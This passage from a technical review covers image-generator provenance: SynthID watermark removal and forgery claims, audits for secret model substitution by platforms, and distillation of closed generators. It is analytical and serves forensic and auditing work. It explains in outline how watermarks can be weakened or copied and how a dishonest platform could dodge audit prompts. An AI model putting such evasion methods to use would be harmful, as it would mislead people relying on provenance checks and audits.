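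However, the average gives only the sum of $r$ and $w$. An investigator would need unmarked pictures from the same generator to tell the watermark from the fingerprint, and Google doesn't normally provide them. The average also misses $v_i$, which may be the more important part of SynthID. Gowal and colleagues trained the encoder to fit each watermark to its picture, so that a pattern taken from one picture would be unlikely to work on another. A recovered pattern may therefore be only part of the real watermark.

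### The April 2026 dispute over SynthID

The developer, who uses the name Aloshdenny, published code and an explanation online. He said the work required only 200 images from Google's Gemini and some signal processing, with no neural networks or inside access. Jess Weatherbed's Verge article *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* reported the claim and concluded that SynthID did not appear to have been broken enough for an unskilled person to remove or add the watermark.

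Aloshdenny's account was more modest than the headline claim. He said he couldn't delete the watermark and could at best "confuse the decoder enough that it gives up". Google's spokesperson Myriam Khan replied, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Both statements can be true if the tool sometimes works. In that statement, Khan didn't say whether Aloshdenny had correctly identified part of the pattern.

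The main weakness of the claim is the choice of detector. Anonymous readers on the forum Hacker News objected that the project measured success with its own detector instead of Google's, and that it used 88 test images and reported a 90% detection rate without explaining the figure. Objections from anonymous readers are weak evidence too, but Weatherbed's article doesn't address them. Weatherbed had not tried the tool, and an image caption in the article refers to fooling "detectors" without naming any.

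A home-made detector that looks for the same average pattern the tool weakens will indicate that the watermark has been removed, even if Google's detector still finds the varying part. The published accounts therefore don't show how often Google's detector would have failed, or whether it would have accepted a watermark copied onto a picture from elsewhere.

Even a test with Gemini would have needed care, because its answer isn't a direct reading of the SynthID detector. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini combines the SynthID check with the model's "own reasoning". The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) also found that Gemini could confuse the results for different files within one chat. Google said in July that it had fixed the problem.

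Research on other watermarks gives some reason for concern. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that attackers can destroy a watermark without knowing how it works. *Reject and Report* (2026) found that an experimental scheme without defences accepted 75% to 99% of forged watermarks. One defence stopped most forgeries, but others still let more than half through in most tests.

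### Generated images that pass as real, and real images marked as generated

Someone who can weaken a watermark can pass off a generated picture as a photograph. The forger gains little if people draw no conclusion when a detector finds no watermark, but the detector makes the forgery more convincing if they take that result as a sign that the picture is genuine.

Copying a watermark onto a genuine photograph causes the opposite error. If a detector found a copied watermark in a photograph of a police officer beating a prisoner, the officer's lawyer could argue that AI had invented the scene. Once people know that someone can copy a watermark, a person who circulates a generated picture can also claim that an enemy planted the watermark in it.

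Published false-positive rates measure how often a detector flags photographs by accident, so they don't measure the risk of forgery. Most photographs flagged by accident would probably be unimportant, but a forger would choose the photograph that matters most.

Real photographs can also carry a genuine watermark. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, notes that Google's sample result describes the file as "made or edited with Google AI". A real photograph that a newspaper sharpened with an AI tool could therefore get the same result as an entirely invented scene. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticises companies for turning such signals into a simple "AI-generated" label on work that a person and a machine made together. If the C2PA record survives, its edit history can help show whether AI edited the picture or generated it.

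To defend against forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest that the provider keep a short numerical summary of every picture it generates and accept a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored summary. A photograph with a copied watermark would normally fail this check. But storage costs money and false matches become more common as the database grows, so the provider may have to delete old entries. An old picture with a real watermark might then fail too.

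### OpenAI, Nvidia and the public detector

OpenAI began adding the SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API in May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup for files that have lost their C2PA metadata. Nvidia had partnered with Google on SynthID a year earlier, but Google's *SynthID Detector* describes that partnership as covering videos from Nvidia's Cosmos model, so it has little bearing on still-image generators.

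In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) announced a detector on 7 October 2026 that anyone can use. It covers files from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Apple will join soon. The detector looks only for SynthID, so it can't recognise pictures from companies that use a different watermark or none.

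*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". Google says false alarms on unmarked files are very rare, but the site's documents give no error rates. Outsiders would struggle to measure them because the site sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would have to check about 3,000 unmarked files without one false alarm.

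A negative result is especially weak evidence about pictures made before or during a company's adoption of the watermark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, posted while the company was introducing SynthID, and 200 real photographs. OpenAI's checker found the watermark in 36 of the generated pictures and none of the photographs. Of the 364 pictures without a detected watermark, 164 (45%) came from GPT-Image-2, so someone who started with even odds would have learned almost nothing from a negative result.

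### When several companies share a watermark

When only Google used SynthID, recognising its pattern was enough to identify the company. Now a picture with the same kind of watermark may come from OpenAI or another partner.

The official detectors can still tell the companies apart. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes watermarks that are only present or absent from those that carry a message, such as a model's name. SynthID can carry a message, and Gowal and colleagues say that partners sharing the system need different messages. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Gemini recognises only Google's watermarks and OpenAI's page recognises only OpenAI's. An investigator who has only noticed a SynthID-like pattern in the pixels can't read the message.

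Altering a picture can also make the watermark's message unreadable while the watermark itself remains detectable. SynthID-O's message has 136 bits. After the harshest combinations of alterations in Google's tests, the detector still found 98.1% of the watermarks but read only 89.5% of the bits correctly, which leaves about 14 wrong bits per picture. Designers can repeat information in the message to correct such errors, but in some cases a detector may find a watermark without being able to identify whose it is.

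### Classifiers that read the watermark

A classifier trained on a closed generator's pictures learns whatever separates them from other pictures. If the generator watermarks every picture, the watermark may be the easiest difference to learn. Livne and colleagues' attribution test included Imagen 3 and Imagen 4, whose pictures probably carried Google's SynthID watermark, so part of the classifier's success with them may have come from the watermark.

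Mistaking a watermark for a trait of the generator matters most when investigators draw conclusions about design. Suppose an investigator trains a classifier to recognise autoregressive generation, using pictures from Google's Nano Banana with SynthID watermarks as the autoregressive examples and unmarked pictures from open diffusion models as the non-autoregressive ones. The classifier could learn to treat the watermark as a sign of autoregressive generation. It would then label any OpenAI picture with SynthID as autoregressive, however OpenAI had made it. A tree that groups generators by similarity could likewise place Google's and OpenAI's models together just because they share a watermark.

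*Beyond Generation* (2026) asked Gemini to judge faces that Gemini itself had generated, with and without the SynthID watermark. Among pictures without a visible logo, the absence of SynthID changed Gemini's probability scores significantly (p = 0.002). But Gemini still identified every picture as AI-generated, even when neither mark remained. This doesn't show that attribution would also work without the watermark, because telling generated faces from real ones is an easier task. The processing that neutralised the watermark may also have left traces of its own.

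An investigator could run a cleaner test with two open generators, A and B, and a public watermarking program such as Adobe's TrustMark. They would train a classifier on watermarked pictures from A and unmarked pictures from B, then test it on unmarked pictures from A and watermarked pictures from B. A classifier that relied on the watermark would get nearly every test picture wrong, while one that relied on the generator's own traces would remain accurate. Watermarking half of each generator's training pictures would stop the watermark from predicting the generator. The test would show how readily a particular classifier learns the watermark instead of those traces, though SynthID might be harder or easier to learn than TrustMark.

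Because OpenAI introduced SynthID gradually, an investigator could compare pictures from a closed generator with and without the watermark. The test would be to train a classifier on unmarked GPT-Image-2 pictures and see whether it recognises watermarked ones equally well. It would need many more than 36 watermarked pictures, because a sample that small could miss a difference of ten percentage points. The marked and unmarked pictures would also need to be of similar age and file quality, in case OpenAI updated the model or the website changed how it compressed uploads.

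Google or OpenAI could settle the question more directly. SynthID changes a picture only after the generator has finished, so they could save the same picture with and without the watermark. Gowal and colleagues say that publishing such pairs would make attacks much easier, but a company could privately run a researcher's classifier on both versions and publish only the two accuracy figures.

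## Checking which model a commercial service runs

Many customers use closed generators through third-party platforms, which pass their requests to a model. A platform that advertises DALL·E 3 could secretly run the much cheaper Stable Diffusion 1.4. Customers who can also buy pictures from OpenAI have a fairly good chance of catching this. A test of about 200 pictures can expose even a platform that substitutes only one request in ten, provided the tester knows how often the test wrongly flags genuine pictures. Proving that a difference comes from substitution is harder, because honest services change too.

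### Motives and innocent changes

The main motive for substituting a different model is cost, since the platform can charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a study of language models, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that a platform may also reroute requests when the advertised model is busy, or run a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Customers might reasonably disagree about whether a quantised copy is still the model they paid for.

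A customer who times their requests might mistake an official update for a switch to a smaller model. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, it cut waiting times by up to half, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 With Sketch* (2026). One product name can also cover several models. The release added two models to the API, Sunburst and Flare, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*. gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that different ChatGPT users got access to different models at different times.

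A platform can also alter the results while running the model it advertises. It may compress the pictures to save bandwidth, block some requests with a safety filter, or rewrite prompts before passing them on. An auditor can rule out official updates as the cause of any differences by sending the same requests to the platform and the official service on the same day, but the platform's processing would still make the pictures differ.

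### VerifyPrompt: a prompt that only one model misreads

*VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, since revised) describes a test that uses a model's quirks. The auditor searches for a few meaningless characters that, when added to an ordinary prompt such as "A photo of a cat", make the advertised model draw something else. In one example, that model drew an excavator while other models still drew a cat. If the platform also returns an excavator, it is probably running the advertised model.

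The search needs only black-box access to the official service. It starts with five random characters, and in each round a small network replaces one of them. The official service then draws several pictures, and the auditor calculates a score for the added characters $\delta$, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=0.8\,S\big(M(p+\delta),\,p\big)-0.2\,I(\delta)$$

Here $p$ is the original prompt, $M$ is the official model, and $S$ is CLIP's average rating of how well the pictures match $p$. A low $S$ means the cat has disappeared. $I$ measures how much greater the effect of the added characters is together than separately. The network learns from changes that beat the best recent score.

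The second term matters because a suffix that works on one model often works on others. Ji Guo and colleagues found that suffixes whose characters interact strongly are less likely to work on a different model. The test's accuracy was 56% to 74% without this term and 89% to 93% with it.

To reach a verdict, the auditor sends the finished prompt to the platform and calculates the pictures' average match with the original prompt, $\bar X_t$. The platform passes if

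$$|\bar X_t-\mu_r|<3\sigma_r$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the official model.

The researchers tested four models, using six others as possible substitutes. The query counts come from a separate comparison of search methods, in which accuracy was slightly lower, at 88% to 90%.

| Advertised model | Accuracy | Average queries to find a prompt |
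|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93.1% | 122 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 90.1% | 140 |
| Hunyuan-DiT 1.2 | 98.2% | 186 |
| DALL·E 3 | 92.4% | 283 |

The paper's F1 score of 98.5% for Hunyuan-DiT, an open model from Tencent, is doubtful because an F1 score can't be higher than both precision and recall, which the paper lists as about 96%. Accuracy was 88% to 89% in two other experiments in the paper. The method may also need more pictures than the table suggests. The published procedure draws five pictures per round, so if "queries" means rounds, the DALL·E 3 search took about 1,400 pictures.

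Ji Guo and colleagues then checked real services and found no substitution. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Hunyuan-DiT on Hugging Face matched their official versions in all ten trials, and DALL·E 3 through One-API matched OpenAI's in nine of ten under the stricter of two criteria. But One-API is open-source software that anyone can install to redistribute access to models, so this result applies only to the installation they tested.

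A dishonest platform could pass the test by detecting suspicious prompts and sending them to the real DALL·E 3, while sending everything else to a cheaper model. The added characters look so unlike normal writing that a simple check using GPT-2, an old language model, flagged all ten audit prompts in a trial and only one of ten ordinary prompts. An honest platform could fail the test if its prompt rewriter removed the odd characters.

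The verdict rule is also poor at detecting occasional substitution. Suppose the cheaper model's average score is ten standard deviations from the official model's. If the platform uses the cheaper model for 10% of requests, the platform's overall average moves by only one standard deviation, and it passes easily.

A rival method uses prompts that give mixed results on the advertised model but consistent results on others. In *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) blended the prompts for a corgi and a bagel in varying proportions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 switched from corgis to bagels when the bagel's share was between 35% and 65%, while another model switched between 60% and 75%. Because these ranges differ, a blend that gives mixed results on one model can give consistent results on another. The method was 96% accurate on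 five open models, compared with 60% for VerifyPrompt's 2024 version, which used a different search, but each percentage is based on only about 25 to 30 comparisons. The method also needs the model's weights, so only the owner of a closed generator could create the prompts for it.

Its pass rule can also fail an honest platform. The auditor generates ten pictures, and the platform passes if its results are at least as evenly mixed as the owner's were. If the owner's ten pictures split five to five, the platform's must do the same, which happens only about a quarter of the time even with a perfectly balanced prompt.

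Owners may instead want to know whether a service runs a modified copy of their model. *CSF* (2026) tests for this through the image API alone. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) has the owner deposit a set of fingerprints with a trusted third party before releasing the model, which would make it harder to accuse the owner of inventing the evidence afterwards.

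### Testing a batch of ordinary pictures

An auditor can also run a fingerprint classifier, such as the one Livne and colleagues built, on pictures that the platform returned for ordinary requests. The platform can't easily recognise this audit because the prompts look like any other customer's. The classifier labels each picture separately, so it can detect a platform that only occasionally substitutes another model. The disadvantage is that compression can damage the fingerprint, while an object in the picture, such as an excavator, remains recognisable.

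Suppose the classifier flags 90% of the cheaper model's pictures as not genuine, and has a false-positive rate of 2%. An honest platform would then have about 2% of its pictures flagged. If a platform sends 10% of requests to the cheaper model, the expected share is

$$0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.02=0.108$$

or about 11%. The table shows how many flags the auditor should require to keep the risk of accusing an honest platform below 1%.

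| Pictures tested | Flags needed | Chance of accusing an honest platform | Chance of catching 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.3% | 64% |
| 100 | 7 | 0.4% | 92% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.7% | 99.9% |

At 20 cents a picture, the largest test would cost $40. Detecting rarer substitution takes many more pictures. If the platform replaced only 1% of the pictures, the auditor would need roughly 4,700 for a 95% chance of catching it. A less accurate classifier also increases the number needed. With a false-positive rate of 10%, detecting 10% substitution would take about 280 pictures.

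All of this assumes that the false-positive rate is right for this platform. If the platform's compression raises the rate from 2% to 11%, an honest platform will look exactly like the dishonest one in the example, and testing more pictures will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. The auditor should therefore measure the rate on official pictures that have been compressed and resized in the same way. The auditor can also check which models the classifier assigns the flagged pictures to. Substitution is more likely if nearly all of them are assigned to one cheaper model than if they are spread among many.

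The auditor should also spread the requests over several days, because a platform that switches models only when it is busy could pass a test of 200 pictures on a quiet morning.

### Anonymous models on public leaderboards

On image leaderboards, people choose between two pictures without knowing which models made them. Companies sometimes enter unreleased models under codenames, and outsiders try to guess the maker. These guesses are a useful test of how well people can identify models from their outputs because the company often reveals the answer later.

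In October 2024, a model called red_panda topped the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. TechRadar's *The mysterious AI image generator that topped benchmarks is now available* says its writers had "no idea" who had developed it. The developer became known only when the London company Recraft claimed the model, as PetaPixel reported in *Mysterious AI Image Generator More Powerful Than Midjourney Breaks Cover* (2024).

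Guesses were more accurate for nano-banana in August 2025. Design Compass' *Nano Banana, a mystery AI model with overwhelming performance* (2025) reported that people in the industry suspected Google because of the pictures' texture and quality. Google confirmed this eight days later, and *What is Nano Banana?* (LMArena), from the leaderboard's operator, explains that the name was a codename for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The texture may have contributed little to the correct guess. Design Compass also mentions Google's habit of using fruit as codenames, and few companies could have built such a strong model.

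The evidence was much better for mona-lisa-1, which appeared on the Arena leaderboard in August 2026. *OpenAI全新图像模型mona-lisa-1现身* (钟, 2026) reports that a developer put the model's pictures through OpenAI's verification tool, which found the company's SynthID watermark. Testers also found that the model's knowledge didn't extend to 2026. GPT Image 2's knowledge ends in December 2025, so they guessed that the new model was an update built on the same base, probably GPT Image 2.5. ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026) rightly cautioned that the watermark couldn't prove which version the model was.

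OpenAI released Images 2.5 four weeks later, which fits the guess. But the release had two models with new names, and by then a second codename, luna-lisa-alpha, had appeared on the leaderboard. Testers quoted in 爱范儿's *最强生图模型要来了？* (2026) thought luna-lisa-alpha's pictures were less grainy than mona-lisa-1's. The guess was therefore almost certainly right about the maker and plausible, but unconfirmed, about the version. If the change in grain was real, an auditor's classifier trained on one test version might not recognise the next.

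Three more models, with names beginning "aurora", followed in October. They briefly appeared in OpenAI's list of API models before testers found them on Arena, so the maker was easy to guess without studying the pictures. A blogger quoted in 智东西's *GPT-Image-3要来了？* (2026) suggested they were GPT-Image-3. OpenAI's next release, on 4 November, was Images 2.6. The Aurora models may have been early versions of Images 2.6, in which case the blogger had the wrong name, or they may equally be something OpenAI hasn't released yet.

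In these cases, watermarks and leaked names were more convincing evidence of who made the model than the look of the pictures. A watermark could also expose a company that sells another firm's model as its own, since an unaltered picture might still carry the original maker's mark.

### More developed audits of language models

The best evidence of substitution comes from services that sell language models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (each is one model as sold by one service) from three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service but only about 37% through the unofficial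 ones.

Yage Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score may come from an unstable service, and that even a fingerprint that matches a different model is only probable evidence of substitution. Such a match also doesn't show that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

Anonymous language models are easier to investigate because services often report a prompt's token count, and models from the same family usually split text into tokens in the same way. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) found that the token count for one such model, Ox Alpha, was always 75 higher than that for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably because of a fixed hidden instruction. Three unrelated models also seemed to match on short prompts, but longer texts ruled them out. Three days after Xi's analysis, Z.ai revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Like an open-set classifier, Xi's method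 can return no match.

Language-model auditors have also made more progress on allowing for innocent changes in settings. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. A different setting, such as the temperature (how random the model's choices are), tends to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for a shared shift. It then counts the answers whose scores are still unusual. The researchers ran the advertised model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and based the threshold on the one that produced the most false alarms. Without this precaution, the test would have flagged one developer's own service, which used an unusual setting.

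The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that ran the advertised model. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups. It almost never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model.

An auditor can't use this method on DALL·E 3 without its weights, but could set a threshold the same way. They could test official pictures made with different compression levels, sizes and prompt rewriters, then accuse a platform only if its pictures produced more flags than any of these variations did.

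Some substitutions may be too subtle for any test of this kind. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell language models from their quantised copies, their accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. As a stronger solution, they suggest trusted hardware, which can certify the program a server is running. But the platform would have to install it, and a dishonest platform has little reason to do so unless customers insist.

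## Training imitation models on a closed generator's outputs

A developer can imitate GPT-4o's image generator without knowing how it works by asking it for thousands of pictures and training their own model to produce similar ones. Engineers call this distillation, with the closed generator as the teacher and the new model as the student. Distillation has improved open models, sometimes after only a few hours of training, but the gains are uneven. A developer can also guess how the closed generator works and build a model based on that guess. This can produce a good model too, but the model's quality doesn't show that the guess was right.

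### BLIP3-o and the guess about GPT-4o's design

In *BLIP3-o* (2025), Chen, Xu and colleagues from Salesforce Research and five universities started from the hypothesis that GPT-4o passes an autoregressive model's output to a diffusion model. That leaves most of the design open, so they ran experiments to work out the rest.

They first compared two kinds of data that the system could generate before producing pixels. One was the compressed array from an ordinary autoencoder, which records fine visual detail. The other was CLIP's summary of what a picture shows, which consists of 64 vectors regardless of the picture's size. A separate diffusion decoder then turns this summary into pixels.

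They also compared two ways to train the system to produce this data. The simpler one minimises the squared difference from the right answer. But if half the training pictures for a prompt have the value −1 and half have +1, the best single guess is 0, which matches none of them. The system also gives almost the same picture every time. The alternative, flow matching, trains a network to turn random noise $x_0$ into the right data $x_1$ along a straight path:

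$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0$$

The network takes $x_t$ and the autoregressive model's output as input and learns to predict the direction $v$. Different noise then leads to different pictures, which can each fit the prompt.

Jiuhai Chen and colleagues tested three of the four combinations on about 25 million images. CLIP with flow matching followed prompts best, both on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. The autoencoder with flow matching scored best on FID, which measures how closely a set of pictures resembles a reference collection. They gave FID little weight, partly because GPT-4o scored poorly on it. They also recommend training the system first to understand images and then to generate them. They present this as a finding but leave the comparison with training both together to future work.

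The finished BLIP3-o model scored higher than the autoregressive model Janus-Pro on GenEval (0.84 against 0.80) but lower on DPG-Bench (81.6 against 84.2). People who compared the two models' pictures preferred BLIP3-o's for both their looks and how well they matched the prompt.

This success is almost no evidence about GPT-4o's design. All three designs tested used diffusion, and the team left out the fourth because it didn't, so the experiment couldn't show whether a design without diffusion would have worked better. Comparing BLIP3-o with Janus-Pro, which doesn't use diffusion, can't show this either, because the two also differ in their language models and training data. Some of BLIP3-o's training pictures came from GPT-4o, so any resemblance between those two models may come from the pictures rather than from a shared design.

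### From prompts to a trained student

*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes distillation in two steps:

$$\mathcal{D}=\{(p_i,x_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad \mathcal{S}=\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$$

The developer collects $N$ prompts $p_i$ and the pictures $x_i$ that the teacher generates from them, then fine-tunes a public model on these pairs with a method $\mathcal{A}$ to get the student $\mathcal{S}$. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls training data from closed generators a "rapidly dominant paradigm".

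The developer needs varied prompts, and usually gets a language model to write them. For *ShareGPT-4o-Image* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some prompts from randomly chosen objects, backgrounds and styles, and others by describing existing pictures. It also wrote editing instructions for 14 kinds of task. The dataset has 45,000 pictures made from text and 46,000 edits. Jiuhai Chen and colleagues instead chose prompts to fix their model's weaknesses. They collected about 60,000 GPT-4o pictures, including about 10,000 for each of several subjects their model drew badly, such as human gestures and landmarks.

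Collecting the pictures is often the main expense. In *Pico-Banana-400K*, Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues (2025) put the cost of Apple's dataset of 386,000 examples of photographs edited by Google's Nano Banana at about $100,000. That is about 26 cents per example, including failed attempts and automatic checking.

The teacher makes mistakes, so the developer has to filter its pictures. Apple's team had Gemini 2.5 Pro score every edit. Following the instruction counted for 40% of the score, blending in naturally for 25%, leaving the rest of the picture alone for 20% and technical quality for 15%. An edit passed if it scored above roughly 0.7, and Nano Banana got up to three attempts. If each part runs from 0 to 1, an otherwise perfect edit would pass even if it scored only 0.3 for following the instruction. Gemini and Nano Banana are both Google models, so they may have the same weaknesses.

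About 258,000 single edits passed. The team also kept 56,000 failed edits, each paired with a successful version, for training a student model to favor the better one. The other 72,000 examples are sequences of two to five edits.

Another way to deal with a generator's mistake is to correct the prompt, so that the student model doesn't learn the mistake. For example, if GPT-4o draws three watches when asked for four, *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the picture and changes "four" to "three" in the prompt.

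Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M*, measured how much such corrections help by having GPT-4o's image model redo the edits in existing datasets. In one experiment, they trained the open model FLUX.1-dev on three versions of the same dataset. It scored 2.94 on the editing benchmark ImgEdit with the original edits, 3.24 with GPT-4o's edits, and 3.40 when GPT-4o had also rewritten instructions to match the new pictures. This is some of the best evidence that the teacher's pictures cause the improvement, because the student and the source of the examples stayed the same.

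Training can be cheap. Junying Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro into Janus-4o on their 91,000 examples in six hours on eight A800 chips, which would cost about $96 at $2 per chip-hour. Janus-4o scored 0.80 on GenEval, up from 0.76, and 85.7 on DPG-Bench, up from 84.1. It also learned to edit pictures, which Janus-Pro couldn't do, and scored 3.26 on ImgEdit, compared with 3.17 for Step1X-Edit, an open model trained on about a million editing examples.

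These gains are modest, and some of the GenEval improvement may come from training on similar prompts about objects and their colours. In the human test, a single evaluator compared the two models' pictures for only 52 prompts, preferring Janus-4o's for 27 and Janus-Pro's for 11, with 14 ties.

### What the student learns

Yuhan Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a stronger open editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, on their full dataset of 1.5 million examples. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the original and with GPT-4o. The first four rows are from the GEdit benchmark and the last is from Complex-Edit. Higher scores are better.

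| Skill | FLUX.1 Kontext | After training on GPT-4o's pictures | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 11 kinds of edit | 6.26 | 7.24 | 7.49 |
| Changing a subject's motion | 5.62 | 7.75 | 5.41 |
| Changing a picture's tone | 7.48 | 6.95 | 8.69 |
| Changing text | 6.10 | 5.45 | 8.45 |
| Preserving what should stay the same | 8.39 | 8.41 | 7.51 |

The student closed about four-fifths of the average gap with its teacher, GPT-4o. Some of the improvement may come from a new text and image encoder added at the same time. But the student got worse at changing text, one of GPT-4o's greatest strengths, so a dataset of 1.5 million pictures doesn't transfer every skill. It also didn't pick up GPT-4o's tendency to alter parts of a picture that should stay the same.

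Style seems to transfer easily. Jiuhai Chen and colleagues report that BLIP3-o could "rapidly adapt to GPT-4o style" and that its pictures soon had fewer visible flaws. But it still struggled with complex human gestures, even though the team had collected thousands of examples to fix that problem.

The student is also limited to the pictures that the developer collects and keeps. Apple's team left out brightness and contrast adjustments because Nano Banana often changed almost nothing, and merging two photographs because the results were unreliable. Even among the edits they included, Nano Banana succeeded at 93% of strong style changes but only 59% of requests to move an object. Requests that the teacher's safety filter blocks never enter the dataset.

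Distillation doesn't recover the teacher's weights either. The student starts with the weights of a public model, and many different sets of weights could produce similar pictures. Distillation also doesn't reveal the teacher's training data, although the student might learn to reproduce a picture the teacher memorised if it appears in the outputs the student trains on.

*Z-Image* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, warns that models trained on one another's pictures may accumulate errors, become more alike and fail to develop abilities that their teachers lack. The motion scores in the table suggest that a student can sometimes beat its teacher, though the new encoder may have caused that gain. A student that combines its own strengths with its teacher's could also still lack abilities that neither had before.

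### Traces of the teacher in the student's pictures

A student model probably doesn't inherit most of its teacher's fingerprint. Livne and colleagues attribute the family groups in their tree to shared parts, and a student usually gets those parts from the public model it was built on. For example, Ye and colleagues made their student, Echo-4o, by training every part of the open model Bagel except its autoencoder. An attribution classifier would therefore probably group Echo-4o with Bagel, even though Echo-4o's training images came from GPT-4o.

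Coarser features, such as colour, are more likely to carry over. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's pictures often have a warm yellow-orange cast unless the prompt asks for something else. An autoencoder preserves broad colours well, so a student could easily learn the cast from its training pictures. But a yellowish picture is weak evidence of distillation, because colour distortions are common across generators (*CoDA*, 2026). In autoregressive models, early errors can grow into a colour cast, and diffusion models tend to produce oversaturated colours when they follow the prompt too strongly.

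One could test whether a model inherits a warm colour cast from GPT-4o by training two copies of the same public model, one on GPT-4o's pictures and the other on photographs of similar subjects. If only the first produced warmer pictures for prompts that don't mention colour or lighting, GPT-4o's pictures would be the likely cause.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, tried to identify the teacher directly. They had ten students and three possible teachers, all open models. They gave every model an empty prompt and the same starting noise, then for each student chose the teacher whose pictures were most like the student's. The method was right 89% of the time with one picture per model, 97% with ten and 100% with fifty.

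This wouldn't work as well on an imitation of GPT-4o, because customers can't set GPT-4o's starting noise, if it has any. The ten students were faster or smaller versions of their teachers, and their developers had access to the teachers' internals. At least three began as cut-down copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the method may have detected inherited weights.

Shi and colleagues also tried a harder version of the test, which had to determine whether a particular student came from a particular teacher. With 50 pictures, it was right for 86% of pairs. Always answering "no" would have been right for 67%, because only ten of the 30 pairs were actual matches.

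A watermark that survives training, which researchers call radioactive, could provide much better evidence. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found that existing watermarks did not survive the training of latent diffusion models on marked pictures. Either the encoder removed the watermark while compressing the pictures, or the model lost it while learning to remove noise.

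A different watermark was designed for autoregressive models. At each step, a secret rule divides the possible tokens into a green list and a red list, and the generator slightly favours the green ones. The detector turns a picture back into tokens and counts the green ones. If half the tokens are normally green, a picture of 1,000 tokens should have about 500, give or take 16, so 600 would be extremely unlikely without the watermark. Autoregressive students trained on watermarked pictures learned the same preference, and the watermark was still detectable in the pictures they generated. *BitMark* (2025) reports a similar result for generators that build images bit by bit.

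*SERUM* (2026) introduced a watermark that can also survive in diffusion models trained on marked pictures. The researchers trained other models on marked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected the watermark in 97% of pictures from SANA and 77% from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell to 52% when they trained only a small set of added weights.

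Even a 52% detection rate would be enough to identify a student model from a few pictures. Suppose an investigator tests ten pictures and requires at least three positives. If the errors are independent, the investigator would identify this student about 96% of the time and wrongly flag an unrelated model about once in 9,000 ten-picture tests.

None of these experiments used SynthID, and Janus-4o can't have inherited it from GPT-4o, because OpenAI adopted it only in 2026. Apple's dataset would allow a test of whether a model can inherit SynthID, since Google watermarks Nano Banana's pictures. Someone could train an open model on the dataset and run pictures it made before and after training through Google's public detector.

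### How providers try to stop distillation

Several providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but a contract can't prevent it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, review the technical defences. Watermarks help only after a provider finds a suspicious model. Providers can also watch for customers who send unusually many or varied requests, but a patient developer can spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic uses a similar defence for its language model Claude Fable 5, sending requests that look like distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If an image service worked the same way, an auditor who sent hundreds of test prompts might get a weaker model and wrongly conclude that the service was cheating its customers.

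Another defence makes small changes to each picture that spoil it as training material. Earlier methods compute these changes separately for each picture. In tests by Zihan Wang and colleagues, three well-known methods added about two minutes per picture, and even the fastest added 4.5 seconds, which is too slow for a busy service.

Their own method, RAPID, adds no delay because it retrains the generator's decoder to make the changes as it draws. The training minimises

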